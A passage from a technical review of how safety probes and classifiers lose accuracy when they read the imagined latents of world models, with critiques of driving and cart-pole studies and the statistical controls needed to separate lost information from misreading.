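The rollouts also have to be independent, and frames from the same crash are not. Suppose 100 unsafe frames come from ten crashes, and the probe catches either all the frames of a crash or none of them. The effective sample size is then ten, and a perfect score only limits the miss rate to 26%. Subramanian allowed for this dependence by resampling whole episodes to estimate uncertainty. This works for averages, but not when the probe misses nothing, because every resample then also has a miss rate of zero. In that case the tester should use the formula above with the number of independent episodes as $n$.

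Finally, the limit applies only to the trained model that produced the latents. Kwon and colleagues tested a single training run. In Subramanian's study, four runs differed only in their random seed, yet giving the model the actions improved its ten-step predictions in some runs and not in others. A retrained world model therefore needs a new test, even if the data and design stay the same.

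## Comparing four predictors to find the cause of a decline

Suppose again that a probe misses 2% of obstacles on encoded latents and 9% on the imagined latents for the same moments. This difference can have three causes. Some of the obstacles may have been impossible to predict from the start of the rollout. The rollout may have lost or corrupted information that the starting latent contained. Or the imagined latent may still contain the information in a form that the probe misreads. Retraining the probe fixes only the misreading, so a tester needs to know how much each cause contributes.

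Four predictors, scored on the same cases against the same outcome labels, can separate the causes:

| Predictor | Input at test time | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded probe | Encoded latent at $t+k$ | Encoded latents |
| Direct forecaster | Starting latent and planned actions | Starting latents and actions, with the outcome $k$ steps later |
| Matched probe | Imagined latent at depth $k$ | Imagined latents at depth $k$, with outcome labels |
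| Transferred probe | Imagined latent at depth $k$ | Encoded latents |

Suppose the thresholds are set so that each predictor raises false alarms on 5% of safe cases, and the encoded probe misses 2% of obstacles, the direct forecaster 5%, the matched probe 6% and the transferred probe 9%. The 3-point gap between the encoded probe and the direct forecaster estimates how much detection depends on observations made after the rollout began. The 1-point gap between the direct forecaster and the matched probe estimates the effect of information lost in the rollout. The 3-point gap between the matched and transferred probes estimates the effect of misreading. Retraining the probe should therefore lower the miss rate to about 6%, but no further.

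"Unforeseeable" here means impossible to predict from this starting latent. The encoder may have dropped something that the images showed, such as how fast a pedestrian was walking. If a second forecaster that reads the raw images and actions clearly outperforms the one that reads the latent, the encoder is at fault. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show that even small encoder errors can matter. They gave a pole-balancing agent the exact laws of motion and added noise only to its encoder. Probes still read the pole's state well from encoded latents, but rollouts drifted far from the truth because each step amplified the initial error.

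The encoded probe won't necessarily score highest either, because many joint-embedding models encode only the current frame or the last few frames. If a van hides a stalled truck at time $t+k$ but the truck was visible at time $t$, the starting latent may contain more information about the truck than the latent encoded at $t+k$. Giving the encoded probe the starting latent and the actions as extra inputs removes this problem.

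### What a comparison of two predictors can show

Most studies so far compare only the encoded and the transferred probe. Cheung and He (2026) made this comparison for LeWorldModel in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They trained a small network to read physical quantities, such as an object's position, from encoded latents. They then froze this network and applied it to both the encoded latent of the next frame and the model's prediction of that latent. The difference between the two errors is the error the predictor adds.

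In one of their three tasks, in which a robot arm moves a cube, the error was already 0.244 on encoded latents (where 1 is the variance of the quantity), and the predictor added only 0.0007. But the predictor was less accurate than assuming that everything keeps moving at its current velocity, and the readings were too poor to reveal its errors. A safety probe that misses most hazards on encoded latents has the same problem, so the encoded probe's score is the first one to check.

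Cheung and He also considered whether their network misread predicted latents because it had never trained on any. To check, they measured the distance between each predicted latent and its encoded partner, which doesn't involve the network. Across 15 versions of one model, this distance had a correlation of 0.85 with the added error. This supports their ranking of models but doesn't rule out misreading. If the predictor shifted every latent in some harmless direction, the distance would grow and the network's error might too, even though no information was lost. Ruling this out would require a matched probe, which Kwon and colleagues also name as the missing test in their CARLA study.

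A good score from a transferred probe is easier to interpret than a bad one, because it shows that the information is present and readable. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses this reasoning. It trained an image decoder on encoded latents and found only a moderate loss of quality on predicted latents, so it attributes the agent's failures mainly to planning. But image quality is averaged over the whole picture, so an obstacle of a few pixels could disappear without changing it much.

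The decoder has to be accurate enough for such a comparison. *LePlanner* (2026) trained one decoder for each of two tasks. The first reproduced unseen frames almost perfectly, so visible errors in decoded predictions could be attributed to the world model. The second was accurate enough to locate the objects, but *LePlanner* warns against treating blur in that decoder's images as evidence about the world model.

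### Why a rollout can't add information

The direct forecaster sets a ceiling for both probes on imagined latents. Let $S$ be the starting latent, including the memory, $A$ the planned actions and $Y$ the outcome label. The world model computes the imagined latent from these inputs and some random numbers $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat{Z}_k = g(S, A, \varepsilon)$$

The computer generates the random numbers independently of the real road, so once $S$ and $A$ are known, $\hat{Z}_k$ adds no information about $Y$.

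Mutual information, written $I(Y;X)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. The information that all three variables together contain about $Y$ can be split up in two ways:

$$I(Y; S, A, \hat{Z}_k) = I(Y; S, A) + I(Y; \hat{Z}_k \mid S, A)$$

$$I(Y; S, A, \hat{Z}_k) = I(Y; \hat{Z}_k) + I(Y; S, A \mid \hat{Z}_k)$$

The last term of the first line is zero, for the reason just given. The last term of the second line can't be negative. Setting the two lines equal gives

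$$I(Y; \hat{Z}_k) = I(Y; S, A) - I(Y; S, A \mid \hat{Z}_k) \le I(Y; S, A)$$

This is the data-processing inequality. The term subtracted in the middle is the rollout's loss, which is the information about the outcome that the starting latent and the actions contain but the imagined latent no longer does.

The same limit applies to miss rates and AUCs. A direct forecaster could match any probe on imagined latents by running the rollout internally and applying the same probe, so the best possible forecaster is at least as good as the best possible probe on imagined latents. This is still true with a hundred rollouts instead of one, because they all come from the same $S$ and $A$.

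A probe that reads a single rollout can fall short of the ceiling even if the world model is perfect. Suppose half of all starts lead to a hazard with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. A forecaster that can tell the two groups apart has an AUC of 0.90. A perfect model samples a hazard in 90% of rollouts from the risky starts and in 10% from the others. If a probe can read only whether the hazard occurs in one rollout, its AUC is 0.82. Averaging over many rollouts raises the AUC to 0.90. Before attributing a gap to the world model, the tester should check whether the gap shrinks when the matched probe reads several rollouts from the same start.

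The inequality can also help interpret a curve over depth. *UWM-JEPA* applied a frozen linear probe for an object's hidden state to a recurrent joint-embedding model. Compared with encoded latents, R² was lower by 0.41 at depth 1 and 0.68 at depth 3, but by only 0.01 at depth 5, the depth the model was trained for. The model computes its depth-5 latent from its depth-3 latent, so the depth-3 latent must already have contained nearly everything needed to find the state at depth 5. Because the states at the two depths are closely related, most of the drop at depth 3 was probably misreading. *UWM-JEPA* likewise attributes the odd curve to the geometry of the predictor and the probe. A matched probe at depth 3 could confirm this explanation.

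### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a probe outputs a single hazard score. On encoded latents, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the road is clear, and mean 2 and standard deviation 1 when it is unsafe. The verifier rejects any plan with a score above 1. Its AUC is 0.92, and it misses 16% of hazards and raises false alarms on 16% of clear cases. Three different faults in the rollout could then change the scores on imagined latents:

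| Latents | AUC | Misses at threshold 1 | False alarms at threshold 1 | Misses with a new threshold giving 16% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 0.92 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| A: all scores halve | 0.92 | 50% | 2% | 16% |
| B: noise doubles the standard deviation | 0.76 | 31% | 31% | 50% |
| C: half the unsafe cases are imagined as clear | 0.71 | 50% | 16% | 50% |

In case A the unsafe scores center on 1, so half of them fall below the old threshold. The ranking hasn't changed, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 restores the original error rates. The matched and transferred probes both have an AUC of 0.92, so comparing them by AUC alone would not reveal that the verifier's miss rate had tripled. The transferred probe therefore also needs a test at its original threshold.

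In case B, a higher score always means a higher chance of danger, so a threshold is the best rule for this score. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A threshold of 0 would bring misses back down to 16%, but it would raise false alarms on half of all clear cases. A real latent has hundreds of dimensions, and the noise may have affected only the direction that this probe reads. A matched probe trained on the whole latent may find a cleaner copy of the same information elsewhere. If it also reaches only 0.76, the information is probably gone.

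Case C is harder to notice because an unsafe case that the model imagines as clear gets the same score as an ordinary clear road. If 1% of cases are unsafe, the share of scores above 1 falls only from 16.5% to 16.2%, which is too small a change to notice when monitoring the scores. Reducing misses to 16% would cause false alarms on 69% of clear cases.

The scores alone can't show whether the world model caused the decline in case C. If half of the hazards were hidden around bends when the rollout began, the direct forecaster will also have an AUC of about 0.71, and a better world model couldn't help with the same starting information. If the forecaster reaches 0.92, the starting latent contained information about the hazards, and the rollout lost it for half of them.

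### When the results come out in the wrong order

The ceiling applies to the best possible predictors, and trained ones can break the expected order. Mao and colleagues compared direct predictors of safety with pipelines that first forecast the future and then judge it. In predicting the safety of a simulated racing car 120 frames ahead, the best pipeline had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 89.35, against 80.89 for the best direct predictor. Both used the same past images, so in principle a direct predictor could have done at least as well. The other three pipelines scored between 73.67 and 78.93, below all four direct predictors.

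Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how such reversals arise. They studied language models, but the argument carries over. Score each predictor by its average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. This loss is the uncertainty that really remains about $Y$ plus the predictor's own error, which is never negative. With $e_M$ for the matched probe's error and $e_D$ for the direct forecaster's, the measured gap between them is

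$$L_M - L_D = I(Y; S, A \mid \hat{Z}_k) + e_M - e_D$$

Suppose the rollout lost 0.05 nats, the matched probe's error is 0.03 nats and the forecaster's error is 0.12 nats. The measured gap is then 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.12 = −0.04 nats. The gap is negative because the forecaster was poorly trained, but it can look as if the rollout created information.

**The direct forecaster may have too little data.** It has to learn from labeled examples how the road and the car change over $k$ steps. The world model has already learned much of this from recordings without safety labels, so the matched probe has an easier task. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error in estimates of usable information. The bound typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. More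 flexible predictors need more data to begin with.

Limited capacity can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but tells a reader nothing if they can't break the code. Decrypting it makes the information usable without adding any. A rollout can also make existing information easier to use. A linear forecaster may fail to predict from a car's position, speed and steering that it will leave the road in ten steps, while the imagined latent at step ten may show the car on the grass.

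**Poor optimization.** *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that training doesn't necessarily find the best network of a given type. A forecaster may therefore fall short even with enough data and capacity. Running several random seeds and a larger network gives some idea of how much the forecaster could still improve.

When the matched probe outperforms the forecaster, the tester should first look for a leak. Perhaps the rollout code encoded a real frame partway through, or the forecaster didn't receive the recurrent memory. If there is no leak, the matched probe's score is the better estimate of what was predictable. The tester can also train a forecaster on the starting latent, the actions and the imagined latent together. In theory the imagined latent adds no information to the other two, but it may make their information easier to use.

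Capacity also affects the comparison between the matched and transferred probes. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) found signs that a small decoder reading a large latent can't be both sharp on encoded latents and robust on imagined ones. A single matched probe for all depths might have the same difficulty. Training a separate probe for each depth is safer, with the same architecture and number of examples as the transferred probe. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the probes rather than the latents.

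### Controls for the probes

A base-rate predictor ignores its input and always outputs the share of unsafe cases in the training data. Its AUC is 0.5, but it can score well on other measures. If 80% of test cases are safe and "safe" is the positive class, as it is for Mao and colleagues, a predictor that always predicts "safe" has an F1 score of 0.89 while missing every hazard. Similarly, the recurrent baseline in *UWM-JEPA* reached 53% accuracy at predicting the direction of a hidden motion because it gave the same answer for all 500 test examples and that answer was right for 265 of them.

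Including a persistence predictor also helps. It assumes that the encoded probe's initial reading will still be true $k$ steps later. An obstacle that is far ahead now will usually still be ahead in half a second, so a good score at short depths may require no prediction. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared three types of world model with a persistence baseline on simple control tasks. The rollouts of models trained on images approached this baseline as depth increased, and in the pole-balancing task they visibly left the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

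Training a probe on shuffled labels gives a baseline score for when there is nothing to find. In Zhang's study of Atari world models, linear probes trained on shuffled labels had an R² of about −0.5 for the ball's position. This is well below the expected 0, so the baseline has to be measured in each setup. In a safety test, an AUC clearly above 0.5 with shuffled labels points to a leak, such as frames from one episode in both the training and the test set.

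The shuffling should be done within each depth, because imagined latents often change in recognizable ways as a rollout gets longer, and the share of unsafe cases changes too. Suppose 10% of cases are unsafe at depth 1 and 40% at depth 15, with equal numbers of cases at each. A probe that detects only depth would have an AUC of 0.70 on the pooled data without detecting any obstacles. Shuffling within depths preserves this advantage, so the control's AUC shows how much of the probe's performance could come from depth alone.

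*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this method to probe language models at different positions in a chain of reasoning, where success also depended on position. The real probes outperformed the shuffled ones by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other. In another control, all states at a position shared one random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by recognizing the position.

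### How powerful the probe should be

Both linear and nonlinear probes are needed to tell whether information is lost or just can't be read linearly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this by passing the true state of the pole-balancing task through an invertible scrambling function. Linear probes did badly even with perfect dynamics, while nonlinear ones recovered the state completely. Adding noise to the dynamics lowered the agent's performance, but the nonlinear probe's R² on encoded latents stayed at 1. A perfect probe score on encoded latents therefore doesn't show that the rollout is accurate.

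A powerful probe can score well by memorizing labels, even if the model doesn't represent the property being probed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this risk in a language model by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training probes to predict it, which is possible only by memorizing each word's label. A small neural network reached 92.8% accuracy on the random labels and 97.3% on real parts of speech, while a linear probe reached 71.2% and 97.2%. The network's part-of-speech score was therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that the model represents grammar.

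For a driving test, the tester could give each stretch of road a random label. If a probe can learn these labels, it recognizes places, so the tester needs to check its obstacle score on new roads.

Hewitt and Liang conclude that a good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the random one. Pimentel and colleagues disagree and recommend the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest lower bound on the information present. Their advice suits the four-predictor comparison better, since a weak matched probe would make information that was only misread look lost. But the verifier's actual miss rate has to be measured with the probe it will use. If that probe is linear, the verifier can't use hazard information that only a large network can read.

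### When a probe learns the driver's habits

In the blind bend example, a careful driver's braking can reveal the truck to any predictor that receives the recorded actions. A matched probe receives them indirectly through the imagined latent, so it may learn that constant speed means "clear" instead of reading the imagined scene. This works very well on recorded drives. But when the verifier evaluates a plan to keep going at full speed, the probe reports a risk of almost 0%, even if 4% of such bends hide a truck.

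*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this problem with an agent that walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1 and hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, so entering the forest and hugging whatever is there earns 0.25 on average. An experienced agent hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies. A model that learns only from that agent's starting points, actions and rewards will therefore predict a reward close to 1 for the plan of entering and hugging. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because the agent almost never hugs a grizzly.

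The direct forecaster has this structure, since it predicts the outcome from a start and a list of actions without the observations in between. Its ceiling is then valid for the recorded policy but too high for plans made in advance. This also distorts the estimated causes, because the future looks more predictable than it is. If the matched probe learns the same patterns, its advantage over the transferred probe looks like misreading that retraining could fix.

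Rezende and colleagues note that recording a policy that ignores what it sees would avoid the bias, but such a policy would need an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting situations. A more practical way to get unbiased test cases is to reset the simulator, take counterfactual actions, and score all four predictors again on those cases. If the matched probe's lead over the transferred probe disappears, that lead came from the driver's habits.

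The tester should also run the rollouts with the wrong actions while keeping the original labels, to measure how much the predictions depend on the actions. In *UWM-JEPA*'s hidden-motion task, accuracy fell from 77% with the correct actions to 64% with wrong ones, so the model used the actions. But it still reached 73% with no actions, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. About 85% of its advantage over that baseline was available from the starting latent alone. A safety probe with a similar pattern could score well on average and still be poor at telling a safe plan from a dangerous one at the same starting point.

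## Two direct measurements: an obstacle probe and a track-safety classifier

Two studies have tested a frozen safety classifier on imagined latents, and each lacks part of the four-predictor comparison. Kwon and colleagues measured an obstacle probe at known rollout depths but did not train a matched probe. Mao and colleagues tested their classifiers on predictions they had labeled by hand, but they did not break those results down by depth.

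### An obstacle probe in CARLA

Kwon and colleagues trained their world model on 96,000 frames of expert driving in two of CARLA's towns. The probe is a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and outputs a logit, the logarithm of the odds that an obstacle is present. On data like its training data, it separated the two classes almost perfectly, with outputs of 0.000 for clear scenes and 1.000 for scenes with an obstacle.

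They tested the probe on 100 clear and 100 obstacle sequences, recording its logit for the encoded latent at the frame where the car encounters the obstacle. They then started a rollout from that frame, using the car's own planned actions, and applied the frozen probe at depths 1 to 15. They reported the AUC and the separation, which is the mean logit of the obstacle sequences minus that of the clear ones.

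| Latents | AUC | Standard error (estimate) | Separation | $d'$ (estimate) | Misses at 5% false alarms (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 0.851 | 0.027 | 4.89 | 1.47 | 57% |
| Imagined, $k=1$ | 0.788 | 0.032 | 3.59 | 1.13 | 70% |
| Imagined, $k=5$ | 0.768 | 0.033 | 3.01 | 1.04 | 73% |
| Imagined, $k=10$ | 0.742 | 0.035 | 2.54 | 0.92 | 77% |
| Imagined, $k=15$ | 0.707 | 0.037 | 2.11 | 0.77 | 81% |

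The estimated columns follow from the reported AUCs. For an AUC of $A$ and $n$ independent sequences of each kind, a common approximation to the standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} + \frac{2A^2}{1+A} - 2A^2\right)}{n^2}$$

AUC falls by 0.144 in total. Treating the encoded and imagined scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 0.046 for this difference, so the fall is about three standard errors. The real uncertainty may be smaller, because both rows use the same sequences, or larger, because the hundred sequences aren't independent: the three routes in the driving tests had only eight obstacle positions in total. The overall decline is probably real for this model, but the drop from 0.788 to 0.768 is too small to interpret by itself. There was only one training run, so it is unknown how much the curve would change with another random seed.

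The quantity $d'$ is the distance between the two classes' mean scores in standard deviations. If both classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this assumption, $d'$ falls by 48% over 15 steps, while the separation falls by 57%. The rest of the fall in separation is shrinkage. The standard deviation of the scores drops from about 3.3 to 2.7, which pulls the two means closer together without making the classes harder to tell apart. The 57% figure, which Kwon and colleagues emphasize, therefore somewhat overstates the loss of discrimination.

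Shrinkage still matters for a verifier with a fixed threshold. Calculating how many more obstacles the verifier would miss requires the mean logit of each class, but the paper gives only the difference between the two means.

This probe would be a weak safety check even without imagination. At a threshold that stops the car in 5% of clear scenes, it would miss more than half of the obstacles on encoded latents (last column). Kwon and colleagues attribute the gap between the near-perfect training result and the AUC of 0.851 to differences between the training and test data. Moving to new data thus lowered the AUC about as much as fifteen steps of imagination did.

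### Whether the transition model is to blame

The probe is identical in every row, so a change in the probe can't explain the decay, but the latents may have changed into a form that the probe misreads. The fixed probe is therefore not enough to show that the decay "isolates the transition model" as the bottleneck, which is what Kwon and colleagues argue in their abstract. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that the probe may be misreading the latents and offer two observations against this possibility.

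The measured AUC keeps falling with depth, whereas a fixed difference between encoded and imagined latents would lower it once, at depth 1, and then leave it constant. But the difference could grow, since each imagined latent is computed from the previous one and can move further from the encoder's output at every step.

A constructed example shows how far this can go. Suppose that obstacle and clear latents differ along one direction, that the noise is equal in all directions, and that a linear probe reads exactly along the direction of the difference. Now let the rollout rotate all latents by an angle $\theta$. The probe picks up only part of the difference:

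$$d'_{\text{read}} = d' \cos\theta$$

If the rotation is 40° at the first step and 1.3° at each later one, the probe's AUC is within 0.002 of every value in the table for imagined states. A rotation preserves all the information in the latents, so a probe matched to the rotated latents would score 0.851 at all 15 depths. There is no reason to think that the latents in this car's model rotate this regularly, but the curve alone can't distinguish a rotation from a loss of information about the obstacle.

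Something similar probably happened in the recurrent model that *UWM-JEPA* used for comparison, where the transferred probe's score recovered at depth 5.

The largest drop comes at the first step and accounts for about half of the fall in $d'$. Kwon and colleagues interpret it as a one-step loss that later steps compound. But the predictor also replaces the encoder at this step, so a sudden mismatch would appear at the same place.

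Unpredictability is unlikely to explain a first drop this large. The obstacles were stationary and the car had just encountered one, so the obstacle's presence one step later should have been predictable. The remaining explanations are lost information, misreading by the probe and sampling noise. Sampling noise arises because the predictor's distribution is usually broader than the encoder's, so a single draw from it can land on the wrong side of the probe's boundary. Averaging the logit over many draws from the same start would show how much of the drop comes from sampling noise.

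Labels are a further problem at greater depths because each sequence kept its label for the whole rollout. If 28% of the obstacle sequences no longer had an obstacle ahead by depth 15, and scored like clear ones, this alone would lower the AUC from 0.788 to 0.707. That share seems high, because the simulator ran at 20 frames per second. If each prediction step covers one frame, the rollout lasts only 0.75 seconds, and a car would have to start very close to the obstacle to pass it in that time.

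The comparison also has no encoded latents from the same steps as the imagined ones, because its encoded row covers only the starting frame. If the car was approaching the obstacle, the encoded latents 15 steps later might score higher than 0.851, and the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

Determining the cause would take a modest extension of the experiment. Replaying the planned actions in CARLA would give a label for every step, and a separate probe for each depth could then be trained on the imagined latents. Training these probes would take many more than 200 sequences, because a network with 320 inputs can easily memorize that few.

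### Avoidance and ensemble disagreement

Kwon and colleagues also report that the car avoided all 28 obstacles in 11 episodes when the simulator gave the planner the obstacles' exact coordinates. Without the coordinates, the car avoided none of nine obstacles on one route and completed 44% of the route on average.

The ablation removed six mechanisms together, so this result does not isolate the practical effect of the probe's decline. Some of the mechanisms used the coordinates to score plans. Others, such as a steering reflex and a set of ready-made motions, produced the avoiding maneuver itself. A planner without them may fail to find a lane change even if its imagined latents represent the obstacle perfectly.

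The planner also did not use the probe's output. It favored latents that resembled obstacle-free expert driving, but in the basic model this preference gave obstacle scenes a log-probability 24.6 nats higher than clear ones, even on encoded latents. Kwon and colleagues corrected the preference by subtracting a term for obstacle scenes. With the probe included in training, encoded clear scenes then scored 133 nats higher than obstacle scenes, but avoidance was still zero. This version is better evidence of a problem in the rollouts, though the planner still lacked the maneuvers to avoid obstacles. A more direct test would add a good lane change to the candidate plans by hand and check whether the planner ranks it above driving straight ahead.

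Disagreement among the world model's five prediction heads could also have warned the planner. Such disagreement is a common measure of uncertainty, since models trained on the same data tend to diverge where the data were sparse. Kwon and colleagues used it as an obstacle classifier, and the AUC was at chance level, 0.52 at depth 1 and 0.51 at depth 15. They conclude that the planner gets no warning when the obstacle drops out of its predictions.

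However, uncertainty should be high where the reading is wrong, whether or not there is an obstacle. Suppose the probe misreads 20 of the 100 obstacle sequences and 20 of the 100 clear ones, and the heads disagree in exactly those 40 cases. Disagreement would then predict errors perfectly, but its AUC as an obstacle classifier would be 0.5 because it flags both classes equally often.

The reported AUC of 0.52 is still some evidence that disagreement does not give a useful warning. If rollouts mainly go wrong by dropping obstacles, errors should be concentrated in the obstacle sequences. A useful warning that flagged 40% of those sequences and 5% of the clear ones would have an AUC of about 0.68. This argument depends on an assumption about where the errors are, which can be avoided by comparing disagreement between the obstacle sequences the probe misses and those it detects. If the probe's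 miss and false alarm rates are equal at depth 15, it would miss about 35 of the 100 obstacle sequences. An AUC computed from 35 misses and 65 detections has a standard error of about 0.06 at chance level, so the existing data would be enough to show a strong warning signal.

### A classifier for track safety

Mao and colleagues studied three camera-based systems. In a simulated racing game, the car is safe while it is on the track. In cart pole, a cart balances a pole, and the state is safe while the pole leans less than 6° from vertical. The donkey car, a small physical car on a two-lane track, is safe while it stays in the right lane.

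Their world models compress each image into a latent (32 numbers in the standard version) and predict later latents with a recurrent network or a transformer. A classifier, which they call an evaluator, then labels the prediction as safe or unsafe. They tested one evaluator that takes latents as input and one that takes images, including images decoded from predicted latents. Both evaluators correspond to transferred probes because they were trained on real observations.

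The comparison used three sets of data. The normal set consists of real images. The shifted set contains 500 hand-labeled predictions with strong visual distortion. The mixed set contains 500 randomly selected predictions, with and without such distortion. The false-positive rate is the share of unsafe scenes rated safe, so it measures missed hazards.

| System | Evaluator | F1: normal / shifted / mixed | Missed hazards: normal / shifted / mixed |
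|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | Latent | 98.8 / 65.7 / 80.3 | 2.2% / 30.8% / 19.6% |
| Racing car | Image | 99.6 / 63.9 / 78.2 | 0.4% / 52.8% / 23.5% |
| Racing car | Image, adapted | 97.1 / 81.7 / 91.3 | 0.6% / 7.1% / 4.4% |
| Cart pole | Latent | 99.7 / 69.1 / 89.3 | 0.6% / 18.3% / 7.7% |
| Cart pole | Image | 99.7 / 67.2 / 91.1 | 0.5% / 21.5% / 9.9% |
| Cart pole | Image, adapted | 99.1 / 76.5 / 96.6 | 1.3% / 16.7% / 10.0% |
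| Donkey car | Latent | 97.2 / 92.2 / 94.7 | 3.1% / 12.0% / 5.3% |
| Donkey car | Image | 96.2 / 93.0 / 94.4 | 2.7% / 18.3% / 6.1% |
| Donkey car | Image, adapted | 96.1 / 94.1 / 96.0 | 3.2% / 9.2% / 5.4% |

For the racing car, the latent evaluator missed 2.2% of hazards on normal data and 30.8% on shifted predictions. A person labeled each image by what it showed, so a wrong forecast doesn't count as an error if the evaluator reads the depicted scene correctly. The increase is therefore mostly due to misreading, which the CARLA experiment could not separate from lost information. The separation is clearest for the image evaluator, because it sees the same picture as the person who labels it. Some of the latent evaluator's apparent errors could come from the decoder, because the latent may contain details that the decoder blurred or distorted.

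Mao and colleagues chose the predictions behind the 30.8% figure for their strong distortion, so it isn't a typical error rate for imagined latents. On the mixed set, which is closer to ordinary use, the latent evaluator missed 19.6% of hazards for the racing car, 7.7% for cart pole and 5.3% for the donkey car. But the share of distorted predictions varies between systems, and the paper gives neither these shares nor the prediction depths. A verifier's error rate might be much lower than these figures at ten frames ahead and higher at two hundred.

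A new threshold probably can't restore the racing-car evaluator. If half of the shifted scenes were safe, an F1 of 65.7 and a miss rate of 30.8% would mean that it also rejected about 36% of the safe scenes. Both kinds of error would then be common, and moving the threshold would only reduce one by increasing the other. The 36% is a rough estimate because the real balance of labels isn't in the paper.

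**Adaptation without labels.** Mao and colleagues reduced the misreading with a method called marginal entropy minimization. For every image it makes several altered copies, for example by rotating them or changing the contrast, and averages the evaluator's outputs over the $B$ copies:

$$\bar{p}(s \mid y) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} V(s \mid a_i(y))$$

Here $y$ is the image, $a_i$ is an alteration, and $V$ gives the probability of the label $s$, safe or unsafe. The method then adjusts the evaluator's weights in one small step to lower the entropy of this average, and classifies the image with the new weights. The entropy is low when the evaluator confidently gives all the altered copies the same label.

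On shifted racing-car predictions, this cut the image evaluator's miss rate from 52.8% to 7.1% and raised its F1 from 63.9 to 81.7. If there were equal numbers of safe and unsafe scenes, the false-alarm rate would have stayed at about 26% to 28%. The evaluator apparently got better at telling the scenes apart rather than just calling more of them unsafe.

The method rewards agreement and confidence, neither of which guarantees a correct answer. If the copies of an unsafe scene receive an average safe probability of 0.7, the adaptation step will tend to raise that probability. For cart pole, adaptation lowered misses on shifted predictions only from 21.5% to 16.7%, and misses on normal images rose from 0.5% to 1.3%, possibly because rotating the picture also changes the pole's apparent angle, which the safety label depends on.

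Mao and colleagues did not adapt the latent evaluator, but suggest doing so in future work. They used a label-free method because labeling many predictions by hand is impractical. However, their recordings already include the real safety label $k$ steps later, so they could have used those labels to train a matched evaluator on predicted latents without any extra labeling.

### Direct predictors and rollouts

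The same study compares direct forecasters, which it calls monolithic, with composite predictors, which forecast the future and then classify it. Mao and colleagues conclude that composite predictors do better overall and that monolithic ones get worse faster as the horizon grows. They tested four models of each type, and the averages over those four give a more mixed picture:

| System | Frames ahead | F1, direct | F1, composite | Missed hazards, direct | Missed hazards, composite |
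|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 26% | 20% |
| Racing car | 120 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 37% | 27% |
| Racing car | 180 | 74.6 | 71.1 | 47% | 35% |
| Cart pole | 10 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 9% | 8% |
| Cart pole | 20 | 93.6 | 97.6 | 27% | 23% |
| Cart pole | 30 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 36% | 36% |
| Donkey car | 30 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 26% | 34% |
| Donkey car | 60 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 34% | 31% |
| Donkey car | 90 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 42% | 42% |

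The claim about horizons holds for the donkey car, where average F1 fell by 13 points for the direct predictors and 10 for the composite ones. For cart pole, both fell equally. For the racing car, the composite predictors fell more, by 18 points against 13 for the direct ones. The best model, a transformer that predicts discrete codes, had the highest F1 at all three racing-car horizons. The composite model with a bidirectional recurrent network was second best at 60 frames but the worst of all eight at 180, with an F1 of 61.5. The choice of forecaster mattered more than the choice between direct and composite prediction.

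Composite predictors have a clearer advantage in missed hazards on the racing car, where their miss rate is 6 to 12 percentage points lower at every horizon. Miss rate is the more relevant measure for a verifier, although a lower miss rate at a similar or lower F1 implies more false alarms. Mao and colleagues cite the donkey car as evidence of this benefit, but on that car the composite predictors missed more hazards at 30 frames and about as many at 90.

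Some of the F1 scores also look suspicious. In all six columns for cart pole and the donkey car, the direct convolutional network has the same F1 to two decimals as at least one other model. At 90 frames on the donkey car, it and the discrete-code transformer both score 77.18, although their miss rates differ. So many matches are unlikely to be due to chance, and a copying error would affect the comparison where the best direct and composite models appear to tie.

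These scores compare predictions with the real future outcome, so they include every source of error. At 60 frames, the racing car's composite predictors missed between 17% and 29% of hazards, compared with 2.2% for the latent evaluator on normal data. Errors in reading imagined latents may account for part of that gap, but the direct predictors, which don't use imagined latents, also missed 25% to 27%. Much of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of predicting the car's position so far ahead, which retraining the evaluator on predictions would not remove. Mao and colleagues also calibrate the predicted probabilities, which makes that uncertainty explicit but doesn't reduce it.

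### Moving and fixed properties

Together, the two studies support the conclusion that a safety classifier's score on encoded latents can greatly overstate how well it reads imagined ones, both in an RSSM and in a world model with separately trained compression and prediction. The hand-labeled predictions show that a classifier can misread imagined latents badly, which weakens the case for attributing the errors in CARLA to the transition model alone. Neither study gives a missed-hazard rate for typical rollouts at a known depth with labels that follow the scene, so an engineer cannot use either to decide how far ahead a verifier should check.

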